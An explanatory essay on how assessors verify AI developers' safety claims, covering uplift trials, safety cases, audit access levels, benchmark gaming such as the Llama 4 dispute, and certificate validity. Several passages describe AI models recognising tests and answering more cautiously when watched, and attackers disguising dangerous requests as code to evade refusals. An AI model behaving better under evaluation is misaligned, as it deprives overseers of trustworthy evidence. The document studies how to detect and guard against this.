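A model that answers questions about viruses may not help a beginner to make one. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned half to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other half to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

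Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial's results are therefore consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

A developer could truthfully say that the trial found no significant increase in completion, but not that the models gave no help. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They had expected about 19% of the internet group to finish, but only 6.6% did, which left the trial too small. It would have needed roughly 500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from that rate.

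The trial is better evidence against a large effect, since the interval excludes a tripling of the success rate. A company that had defined "significant uplift" as a threefold increase could cite the result in its favour, but not if it had chosen a twofold increase. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore want developers to publish the threshold in a claim about uplift and their reasons for choosing it.

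Other results suggest that AI did help somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the others, and at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, although the interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the main one, so it deserves less weight.

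These results cannot certify a current model, because the participants used models from mid-2025, received only four hours of training in how to use them, and did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case. A more capable model or a more experienced user could produce a different result.

### Safety cases

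No single test can show that a risk is acceptable, so engineers in fields such as nuclear power write a safety case, a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer in the running example might argue as follows.

1. The model refuses at least 99.9% of requests in the defined class. The evidence is the random test.
2. The class includes the requests that would matter most to someone making a chemical weapon. The evidence is a review by chemists.
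3. Skilled attackers rarely get around the refusals, and the company detects and blocks most of those who keep trying. The evidence is a set of expert campaigns and the monitoring records.
4. The few answers that get through add little to what an attacker could already find. The evidence is a trial with human participants.

The developer would then conclude that the model adds no more than an acceptable risk. Because the steps are set out, a critic can challenge a particular one. For example, an assessor might accept the random test but point out that the chemists never considered requests disguised as computer code.

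The format also shows how doubts add up. If each of the four steps has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 20%. A shared assumption is more dangerous because several steps can fail at once. For example, steps 1, 3 and 4 may all fail if the model recognises tests and behaves better in them. Kaur suggests calculating the most that each piece of evidence could contribute, so that nobody claims more confidence than the whole set supports. However, Kaur is not sure that this would work for real safety cases, which mix numbers with expert judgement.

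Even a sound argument also needs an agreed limit on acceptable risk, which testing cannot supply.

### How much does the auditor see?

The evidence an assessor can gather depends on access. Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that run from one to four. An auditor with excellent access might conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor, so a high level does not mean that the company is safe.

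| Level | Duration | Access | Can detect | Could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through a programming interface, with filters on or off; some internal information; written assurances | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safety policies | Abilities that take skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
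| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of training and test logs; decision records; safety cases; staff in several departments | Negligence; selective use of favourable results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not examined; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full; training data; relevant internal messages; any system, decision or relevant employee | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception; tampered hardware |
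| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The above, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including quite small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. As an example of such companies, they suggest those that have produced, within the past year, a system no more than three months behind the best available. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year.

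A January 2026 paper reported that early AAL-1 audits had already taken place and predicted that AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year. It described AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible with existing technology, but said that AAL-3 could be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if serious investment began soon. To rule out a secret training run, an auditor would need a reliable account of how the company had used all its computing hardware, and proof that nobody had altered the logs or the chips. Methods that protect both the company's secrets and the auditor's tests exist only in small trials.

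Recent assessments fall towards the lower end of the scale. METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol resembled AAL-1. METR used the model through an API, had a version without the usual safeguards, and received written answers from OpenAI. OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information, and METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Apollo's four months at OpenAI would be long enough for AAL-2, but that level also covers the company's practices more broadly, and Apollo is examining only four claims about subversion.

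Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks that auditors mainly need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents may be as helpless as one with none. An employee can explain which documents matter. Chiodo also argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, which would be hard for most of the organisations that now assess frontier models.

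An AAL-1 auditor could run the refusal test for the 99.9% claim but would largely have to trust the developer that customers receive the same model. At AAL-2, the auditor could check this by comparing statistical signatures of answers from the tested model and the one customers receive, and could repeat a sample of the developer's tests. At AAL-3, continuous monitoring should reveal whether the developer later weakened a filter. The random test would take at least 2,995 requests at every level.

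## How can an assessor detect a misleading submission?

Suppose a certifier sends a model 3,000 dangerous requests and the model refuses them all. The certificate could still mislead buyers if the developer submitted a more cautious model than the one it sells, or had already failed the same test 99 times. An assessor can detect some of these problems with an ordinary customer account, but others only with access to the developer's internal records.

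| How the submission misleads | Check | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Different model from the one sold | Match the tested model's identifier to the model serving customers, or compare their answers | The model's weights or secure hardware; a customer account for weaker tests |
| Selected test runs | Match the result to a register of planned tests and a log of every run | Complete logs and computing records |
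| Training on the test | Test with new requests from the same class; search the training data | Ordinary use of the model; the training data |
| Weak elicitation | Repeat the test with better tools and settings | The model without its filters; records of earlier attempts |
| Omitted incidents | Compare the developer's list with complaints, alerts and interviews | Internal records and staff |
| Narrowed scope | Compare the certified wording with the advertising and the products on sale | Mostly public documents |

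### The Llama 4 dispute

LMArena, a website now called Arena, ranks chatbots by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers they prefer. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena for "an experimental chat version" of its Maverick model. That version ranked second. The downloadable version of Maverick ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

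LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version tended to write long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have said more clearly that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters, and promised to change its own policies.

heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* offers a partial defence. The rules did not expressly forbid customised models, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the name. But nothing told readers that the score did not apply to the model they could download. Meta's head of generative AI denied training on test sets and blamed uneven results elsewhere on services that were still setting up the models. That would not explain the LMArena gap, since Meta had submitted a different model. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher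 like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The fall from second to 32nd does make the gap look larger than it was, because many models' scores differ only slightly.

LMArena could test the released model because Meta had published its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its rules as of April 2026, requires a company that wants a public score before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the ranking until it can test the released one. The confirmation is a specific statement that somebody can later show to be false, though it doesn't prove that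 the models match.

### Comparing answers from outside

If a model runs only on its developer's servers, an assessor can buy access and compare its answers with those from the certified version. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on models and their quantised copies, which store the weights less precisely to save memory. Software trained to tell the two apart by their writing was right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model to identify itself revealed its family and maker but not reliably its size, and an operator could instruct it to give another name. Log probabilities, which record how likely each word was according to the model, gave better evidence, but some companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, did not provide them in March 2025.

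A dishonest company might also send only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) measures how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. When one request in ten went to a substitute, the method detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. If ten services in a thousand cheat, a test with those rates would catch about seven of them and could wrongly flag 68 honest ones. A positive result therefore justifies inspecting a service, but not withdrawing its certificate.

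Honest services can fail such tests just because they give the model different standing instructions. *AgentProv* (2026) describes a test meant to avoid this problem by comparing which tools an AI agent chooses to use. The test detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models. The paper also cites an earlier study in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers that differed statistically from the reference model's.

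Cai and colleagues point out that a company could recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model, much as Volkswagen's software recognised emissions tests. An assessor can make this harder by buying access under another name and mixing new test requests with ordinary ones.

### Hashes and secure hardware

A more direct check uses a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one weight gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code under a modern hash function. The certificate can include the hash of the tested weights, and an inspector can recalculate it from the file on the company's servers. The filters and standing instructions need hashes too. Matching hashes show that the files are the same, but not which files the company used to answer a customer's request.

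*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that links a model file to the test and to the model's later answers. It uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the computer's operator should not be able to read.

1. The sealed environment starts from published software, and the chip signs a record of what it has loaded.
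2. The developer and the assessor check this signature. The developer then sends the weights in encrypted form, and the assessor sends the test requests and scoring software in the same way. Neither sees the other's material.
3. The environment calculates hashes of the model, the software and the requests, then runs the test.
4. It signs a statement linking these hashes to the result and publishes the statement in a public log.
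5. When a customer later uses the model in another sealed environment, each answer comes with a signed statement that the certified model produced it.

The prototype ran an eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, with each parameter compressed to four bits. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (word fragments), compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor. If each answer were 500 tokens long, a test of 3,000 requests would cost about $87 instead of $1.80 and take more than nine days instead of two hours. Schnabl and colleagues expect that secure graphics processors could reduce the extra cost to about five times the normal amount.

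Model size is a bigger obstacle than cost. Large frontier models need several graphics processors, and Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that a secure environment could not yet span several. They compressed the model to fit, but this changed what they were testing. The compressed version answered 51.4% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full version. The system can prove that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike.

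Everyone must also trust the hardware's maker, which was Amazon in the prototype. The developer could repeat the test on hardware from several makers, but then a flaw in any one maker's hardware could expose the weights.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights or requiring anyone to trust special hardware. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proposes a method in which the developer first publishes a commitment, a code calculated from the weights that fixes them without disclosing them. The assessor then sends a request, and the developer runs the model and returns the answer with a proof for each layer. Each proof shows that the layer used the committed weights and passed its result correctly to the next. The assessor checks every proof and the links between them. If all are valid, the developer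 could have faked the answer only by breaking the underlying cryptography.

These proofs are quick to check but slow to produce. *DiFR* (2025) compiles the computational overhead of earlier systems, including zkLLM. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a faster method with a weaker guarantee. The developer commits to a record of the model's internal calculations, and the assessor checks a few randomly chosen paths through it. This should expose a model that behaves very differently from the one claimed, but it doesn't prove that every step was correct, and it reveals some of the weights.

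| Method | Parameters | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| NanoZK (Wang) | 124 million | About 14 minutes, projected from smaller tests |
| zkLLM, as cited in *DiFR* | 13 billion | 803 seconds per pass through the model, plus 986 seconds for commitments |
| Another system cited in *DiFR* | 7 billion | 2,646 seconds per token |
| Random paths (Anchuri and colleagues) | Tested on models of up to 7 billion | Milliseconds |

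A model normally makes one pass for each token it writes. If zkLLM proved every pass separately, it would take about 38 years to prove 3,000 answers of 500 tokens each. *DiFR* estimates that a single answer of 2,000 tokens would take 18 days to prove, plus 23 days for commitments. The commitment figure may be too high, since a developer needs to commit to its weights only once, as *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper on proofs of training, points out.

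An assessor could ask for proof of a random sample of answers rather than all of them. The developer would first commit to all its answers and the weights behind them, and the assessor would then choose which answers the developer must prove came from those weights. As with release decisions, a sample of 59 would have about a 95% chance of exposing a developer that had used another model for 5% of the answers.

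Even a perfect proof would not show whether the test was good. The 3,000 requests might all be versions of one question, or the judge might have mistaken dangerous answers for refusals. A proof that the certified model wrote a recipe for nerve gas would still be valid, because it establishes which model wrote the answer, not whether the answer is safe. Wang also excludes how the developer trained the model and whether attackers can manipulate it.

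### Selected test runs

Consider a model that fails 0.2% of the time, twice the rate in the developer's claim. Its chance of refusing 3,000 random requests in a row is 0.998³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.25%. If the developer secretly runs the test 100 times with new requests, the chance of at least one clean run is

1 − (1 − 0.0025)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 22%.

After about 280 attempts, the developer would be more likely than not to have a clean run. It could then submit that run and delete the others. Every answer in the submission would be genuine, and a zero-knowledge proof would confirm this.

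Something similar happened on LMArena, though the size of the effect is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that companies could test several unreleased models there and publish only the best result. The researchers counted 27 versions that Meta tested privately in the month before it released Llama 4. They also submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competing developer.

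Arena replied that the two scores' margins of error overlapped. They did, but that overlap is also why a company misleads people when it publishes only the higher score. Arena put the gain from 50 private tests at about 11 points after 3,000 votes and said the gain would disappear as new votes came in. Singh and colleagues' simulation suggested a much larger gain, but Arena objected that they had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. The paper's own summaries are also inconsistent, with one giving a gain of about 100 points from ten versions and another about 50 from twenty.

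Arena's point about new votes suggests that a certifier could remedy this by drawing 3,000 new requests and running the test itself. The developer's secret runs would then no longer help, and the model's chance of passing would fall back to 0.25%.

The certifier must also prevent the developer from retaking the official test until the model passes. Before each attempt, the developer should register the model's hash, the class of requests, the number of tests and the pass mark. The registry numbers each attempt and publishes the result even if the model fails or the developer withdraws. Readers can then see if a clean result came on the hundredth attempt. The certifier can also require longer tests if it expects many attempts. With about 7,600 requests per test, a model that fails more than 0.1% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of passing at least once in 100 attempts.

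Arena now has a rule of this kind for public models. Once a test begins, nobody can stop it, and Arena publishes the score. Companies may still test several unreleased versions privately. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions.

Registering test runs in advance is not enough when the developer runs the tests itself and the assessor only reviews them. The developer could do 100 practice runs first, then register a clean run afterwards with a false date. The assessor needs a log that records every run automatically. Each entry can include a hash of the previous entry, so deleting run 37 would break the link to run 38. If an outsider held copies, the developer could not rewrite the whole log without being detected.

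The developer could still use a computer that the log didn't cover. An auditor could look for unexplained computing use, but 100 runs would leave little trace. At the ordinary price in Schnabl and colleagues' experiment, 300,000 answers of 500 tokens would cost about $180, although a frontier model would cost more. An assessor that cannot account for all the computing should run the final test itself.

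### Training on the test

A developer can also train a model on the test questions, sometimes by accident, because published questions spread across the web. Singh and colleagues tested how much related training data could help by training a model on different amounts of data from LMArena. When they raised the share of LMArena data in the training mixture from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. Arena objected that ArenaHard does not represent its public ranking, because ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge. But a certifier that also uses a fixed set could be misled in the same way.

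An assessor can check whether a model has learned the test by writing new requests from the same class. If the model fails three of 3,000 old requests but 30 of 3,000 new ones of similar difficulty, it probably has. This check needs only ordinary use of the model. To find out how it happened, the assessor has to search the training data, and even that can miss reworded questions. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 2025 index in which no major developer adequately disclosed the overlap between its training and test data.

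Proofs of training might eventually let developers show what data they used without publishing it. *zkLLMPoT* estimates how long this would take for models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters by adding up the times for separate operations, which falls short of proving a frontier developer's full training run.

If the assessor sends new requests to the developer's servers, the developer can record them, so they do not stay secret for long. Secure hardware avoids this problem. Without it, the assessor should assume it can use each set of requests only once.

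### Weak elicitation, omitted incidents and narrow scope

A developer that wants to show its model cannot help make a virus might try ten sets of tools and instructions and submit the result from the least successful one. The assessor should choose its own tools and instructions, test a version of the model without filters, and ask for a log of everything the developer tried. If the developer's best internal result is well above the submitted one, the submission is misleading. But if the assessor succeeds with a technique the developer never tried, the developer may have just tested badly.

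Omitted incidents are harder to find because the assessor may not know that anything is missing. The assessor can compare the developer's list with customer complaints, security alerts and interviews. Suppose the list has 30 incidents and the assessor independently finds 20, 15 of which are on the list. The list seems to include about three-quarters of all incidents, so the true total is probably near 40. This estimate is too low if the developer and the assessor tend to find the same conspicuous cases. The assessor may learn of an incident that the developer never recorded only if an employee mentions it.

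A submission with a narrow scope can mislead even when every result in it is correct. A developer might obtain a certificate that covers only single requests in English, then advertise that its model "refuses 99.9% of dangerous requests". Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that research papers include a "claim inventory", which lists each safety claim with its scope, the evidence needed to judge it and any doubts caused by limited access. A certifier could require developers to submit a similar inventory and compare it with their advertising. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to change the scope of an audit when problems appear, and to choose their own measures.

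### What if the developer did not know?

Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so an honest developer can submit the right model, report every run and still make a false claim. Whether the developer has misrepresented anything depends first on what it said. A statement about only the test result would still be true, but the general 99.9% claim would be false if the model refused requests from customers less often.

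Fraud requires knowledge or recklessness as well as a false statement. Evidence of 100 secret runs would help prove knowledge. If a model recognises tests, a court might ask whether staff had seen signs of this, whether anyone had compared the test results with customers' conversations, and whether managers had refused to investigate. The International AI Safety Report had warned of the general problem by 2026, but that warning alone would not show that a developer knew its own model was affected. If the developer found out after receiving the certificate and kept advertising the 99.9% figure, it could no longer claim ignorance.

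## How does a certificate stay valid when models and standards change?

Suppose the developer with the 99.9% claim gets its certificate on 1 March 2027. The certifier tested the right model with new requests, and there were no secret test runs. The certificate lists the model version, the class of requests, the test conditions and the first edition of a refusal standard invented for this example.

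This certificate could become outdated over the following year if the developer updates the model, people use it differently, the standards body revises the standard, or the test stops measuring what it once did. The March result would still be true, since the model did refuse those requests that day, but a buyer who reads the certificate in November wants to know whether it still applies.

### The developer updates the model

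In April the developer retrains the model to write better code. This changes the hash of the weights, so on a strict reading the certificate no longer covers the model that customers receive. The new version may still refuse dangerous requests exactly as the old one did.

Repeating the whole test after every update would show whether the certificate is still valid, but would take a lot of labor. A developer that changed its filters every week would need 52 tests a year of about 3,000 requests each. Judging the answers at two minutes each would take about 5,200 hours, or roughly a year's work for three chemists.

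Regulators therefore try to separate minor changes from "substantial modifications", which require a new assessment. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's unofficial consolidated text, gives the EU definition. A change to a high-risk system is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment even if only existing customers keep using it.

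The EU does not certify general-purpose models, but the same rule would make sense for the refusal certificate. The change is plainly substantial if the April version refuses only 99.7% of dangerous requests, and probably not if it still refuses 99.95%. But nobody knows the new version's refusal rate until someone tests it, so the rule can reduce testing but cannot remove the need for it.

Who decides whether a change requires a new assessment depends on who assessed the system. If a notified body issued the certificate, the provider must tell it about any planned change that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether to carry out a new assessment or supplement the existing certificate. Providers that assess their own systems, including most makers of hiring and credit software, make the decision themselves and have an incentive to call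 a borderline change minor.

The AI Act also allows for changes that the provider planned from the start. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes to it are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in detail in the technical documentation, including how the system will stay compliant. In the running example, such a plan might let the developer add patterns to its input filter if it leaves the weights unchanged and tests each new filter on 3,000 fresh requests. The April retraining would fall outside this plan and end the certificate unless the new version passed its own test. A plan that allowed the developer to "improve the model from time to time" would cover almost anything, so the assessor needs to examine the plan as carefully as the model.

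Small changes can also add up. Suppose the certified model fails 0.05% of the time and each of ten updates raises this by 0.01 percentage points. No single update looks important, but after the tenth the failure rate is 0.15%, well above the limit. The assessor should therefore compare each version with both the one that passed the test and the previous one. The AI Act helps by requiring the technical documentation to describe the relevant changes over the system's whole life.

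### The use changes

In June the developer starts letting customers fine-tune the model, which means training copies of it further on their own examples. The original model is unchanged, so its certificate stays valid. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so the certificate does not cover the customised copies.

The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, gives a new fine-tuning capability, the release of a model's weights and an added feature as examples of a substantial modification. The definition covers significant changes in how a developer deploys a model, if they make an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. This is nearly circular, since the label's main purpose is to determine when a developer must report on such assessments. The definition also fits the April retraining badly, because the developer would deploy the retrained model in the same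 way as before. The retrained version might count as a new model, though. The Under Secretary for AI Security would have 180 days after the bill became law to write clearer criteria.

Those criteria would matter a great deal if Congress passed the rival American AI Security Act instead. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to resubmit a model to the National Security Agency after a substantial modification. A review could take 60 days, so a developer that made such a change every two months might always have a version waiting for approval.

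The AI Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by the provider's promotional materials and statements, so new advertising can change that purpose. If the maker of RIOT, the film installation that reads visitors' emotions, began advertising its software to shops as a way to measure customers' reactions, the software could need a new assessment even if its code stayed the same. This rule is sensible because buyers act on what the seller tells them.

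The developer may also have no part in the change. Suppose that in March 90% of dangerous requests are single questions, which the model fails 0.02% of the time, and 10% come in long conversations, where it fails 0.5% of the time. The overall failure rate is

0.9 × 0.02% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 0.068%.

If long conversations grow to 30% of the total, the rate becomes

0.7 × 0.02% + 0.3 × 0.5% = 0.164%.

The model now fails to meet the 99.9% claim, although neither the developer nor the standards body has changed anything. A certificate that reported the two rates separately would stay valid, because readers could work out the overall rate for their own mix of requests. If it gave only the combined figure, the certifier would have to keep checking what users ask.

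### The standards body revises the standard

In September the second edition of the refusal standard appears, with more demanding tests of long conversations. Whether the certificate stays valid depends on how it refers to the standard. A dated reference names a particular edition, so the certificate still correctly states that the model met the first one. An undated reference means whichever edition is current, so the developer has to meet requirements that did not exist when the certifier tested its model.

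Dated references are fairer to the developer and more precise, but a buyer who has never heard of the second edition may assume that an old certificate is as good as a new one. Certification schemes can deal with this through a transition period, for example by accepting either edition until 1 March 2028 and then withdrawing certificates from models that have not passed the second. If the first edition missed something dangerous, six months is a long time to leave buyers uninformed, so the certifier should publish the weakness at once, even if it gives developers time to fix it.

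It should also run both editions on the same model during the transition. Suppose the model refuses 99.95% of requests under the first edition and 99.6% under the second. The better test has revealed a weakness that the model already had in August. A reader who saw only the March and September scores might conclude that the developer had let the model deteriorate.

In the EU, a new edition of a standard creates a presumption of conformity only once the Commission has published its reference, which can be later than the day the standards organisations release it. The Commission's own common specifications end more abruptly. Once the Commission publishes the reference to a harmonised standard covering the same requirements, it must repeal the matching parts of the specifications, and the article that requires this sets no transition period. Companies that built their assessments on common specifications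 would get one only if the repealing measure included it.

### The test stops measuring what it did

By November, attackers have learned to disguise dangerous requests as fragments of computer code, a method the standard's test does not include. The certificate is still formally valid because the model version, the stated use and the edition of the standard have not changed. But it is now much less useful as a guide to how the model handles real attacks.

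Capability tests can also become less useful over time, as SWE-bench Verified did. The benchmark has 500 problems from real software projects. For each problem, a model changes the project's code, and automatic tests check whether the change works. Software developers screened the problems before OpenAI released the set in 2024, and for a time it was a standard way to compare coding models.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

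Because OpenAI picked problems that models found hard, the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. About 82 problems were faulty, or 16.4% of the 500, and the 362 that OpenAI did not pick may contain further errors. If the tests for those 82 problems rejected every correct answer, a flawless programmer would score only 83.6%. A model that had memorised the expected answers could score higher. Faulty tests lower scores and memorisation raises them, by amounts that differ between models, so nobody can correct old scores by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

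OpenAI sells coding models, so it has an interest in which benchmarks people trust. But the problems are public, so other researchers can inspect the tests it called faulty. The audit is strong evidence that a test can pass expert screening, become widely used and still fail about a year and a half later. A certificate stating that a model "solves 80% of SWE-bench Verified" could be accurate and still give a buyer little idea of how well the model programs.

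Changes in models can also make a test unreliable even if the test itself has no errors. Krywko describes an August 2026 experiment in which Transluce kept the tasks the same but varied the user's apparent identity. Models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI laboratory. Older models sometimes showed in their written reasoning that they had identified the user, but newer ones did not. The effects were small on average, but even a small difference can make a claim of 99.9% false. A model that refused 99.95% of an assessor's requests but 99.85% of a customer's would pass the test and still fall short of the claim in use.

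### Expiry dates and surveillance

An expiry date is the simplest protection against changes that nobody reports. The European Commission's *Article 44* limits certificates from notified bodies to five years for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices, and to four years for Annex III systems such as RIOT. The provider can then request an extension of up to the same length, which requires a reassessment.

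A four-year certificate lasts a long time by the standards of frontier AI. In June 2026 Anthropic estimated that models' time horizons, the measure METR applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, were doubling roughly every four months. If this continues, horizons will grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, in six months and by a factor of 8 in a year. Over four years the factor would be 4,096, though nobody should rely on the trend for that long.

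Time horizons do not measure risk. METR's come mainly from software tasks and are weak evidence of whether a model will help with a chemical weapon. A model that can work on its own for eight times as long may also refuse dangerous requests more reliably, or its developer may restrict who can use it. A certified version does not become more capable because its competitors do, although better tools can improve it. The figures mostly show how quickly a standard written for one generation of models can end up applied to a very different one. They are therefore a stronger argument for frequent review of standards, and of certificates that cover a changing product, than for short certificates on a fixed version.

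Surveillance covers the time between a certificate's issue and its expiry. In the EU, a notified body may test certified systems again during its periodic audits. If a system no longer meets the requirements, the notified body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate, unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline. The body must give reasons for its decision and consider whether it is proportionate, and the provider can appeal.

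Surveillance tests can be much smaller than the original one, but their results are less conclusive. Suppose the certifier sends the model 500 fresh requests every three months. If the failure rate has risen from 0.05% to 0.3%, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − 0.997⁵⁰⁰, or about 78%. If the model has not changed, the chance is still about 22%. A single failure should therefore lead to a full test before anyone withdraws the certificate.

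The certifier could also examine a sample of real conversations. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model when it "doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random sampling doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. Both points seem right for the refusal certificate. Real conversations would show whether the mix of requests had shifted since March, but an expert who came up with the code disguise in a laboratory might have warned the developer before attackers used it.

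### What American lawmakers have proposed and enacted

The FRONTIER Act and California's SB 813 deal with change mainly by regulating the assessors. The table compares them with the EU rules for systems that need a notified body.

| | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act (proposed) | California, SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular review | Certificate expires after four or five years at most, with periodic audits before then | IVO reports at least every six months | IVO reports on its methods every year |
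| Earlier review | A substantial modification, or a finding that the system no longer complies | The IVO finds that an earlier conclusion no longer holds, or the Under Secretary orders an assessment | None required |
| Keeping the rules current | The Commission may update the assessment procedures in light of technical progress | The Under Secretary reviews the minimum requirements for frameworks every year | The state agency must "regularly review" its requirements and criteria |
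| Assessors with obsolete methods | No specific rule in the provisions on certificates | Loss of licence | No specific rule |

Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would have to follow its plan for keeping its methods current and watch for changes that overturned its earlier conclusions. After new information, unexpected abilities or a material change to the model, the IVO might conclude that the developer's safeguards were no longer adequate, that its own recommendations no longer went far enough, or that something the developer had told the government was no longer accurate. The IVO would then have seven days to send a supplementary report to the developer and the Under Secretary. The developer would have seven days to respond, and the IVO would have another seven to judge the response.

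If the code disguise appeared on 1 November and the IVO concluded on 10 November that its favourable finding no longer held, the IVO would have to report by 17 November, which is fast for certification. But the deadline runs from the IVO's conclusion, so an IVO that investigated slowly could take months without missing it. The Under Secretary could order an assessment at any time, including after a substantial modification, which offers some protection against a slow IVO.

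The public might learn of the problem much later, because the bill requires the regular reports to be published but not the supplementary ones. A hospital could read a favourable summary in September and not find out until the spring that the IVO had changed its conclusion in November. A short public notice that an earlier finding no longer held would tell people sooner without revealing how the attack worked.

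The bill's strongest measure would require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if changes in technology made its methods obsolete for verifying that a developer had adequately reduced catastrophic risk. This gives IVOs a strong reason to keep their methods up to date. It could also cause trouble if a new kind of model made every IVO's methods obsolete at once, because the government would have to remove all the verifiers when it needed them most. The bill provides for expert panels to advise on revocation, and the Under Secretary's regulations could perhaps give IVOs time to update their methods first.

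The bill does not explain what would happen to the reports of an IVO that lost its licence. In the equivalent EU case, where a notified body loses its designation, certificates can stay provisionally valid if another body takes immediate responsibility for the systems and finishes its own assessment within 12 months.

SB 813 is less strict. According to the text on GovBuddy, California's Government Operations Agency must revise its requirements and criteria as appropriate to reflect new technology, changes in state law, industry standards and best practice. The law sets no interval, so the agency could argue that a review every three years was regular. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation, and the grounds it must consider include failure to follow appropriate standards and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's competence. Outdated methods might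 fall under either, but the law does not mention them. The IVOs' annual reports should at least let the agency see which IVOs still use the previous year's tests.

### Should the law fix the outcome or the test?

A technical standard specifies a test, such as 3,000 requests from a defined class with no failures. An outcome standard specifies the result the developer must achieve and lets assessors choose the tests. The FRONTIER Act sets an outcome standard by requiring that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

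Fathom argues that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work". SWE-bench Verified supports this argument. If a law had required developers to report their scores on that benchmark, those scores would now be misleading, and amending the law could take years. A related problem is that a legal duty can be ready long before the technical standard it depends on, as has happened in Europe.

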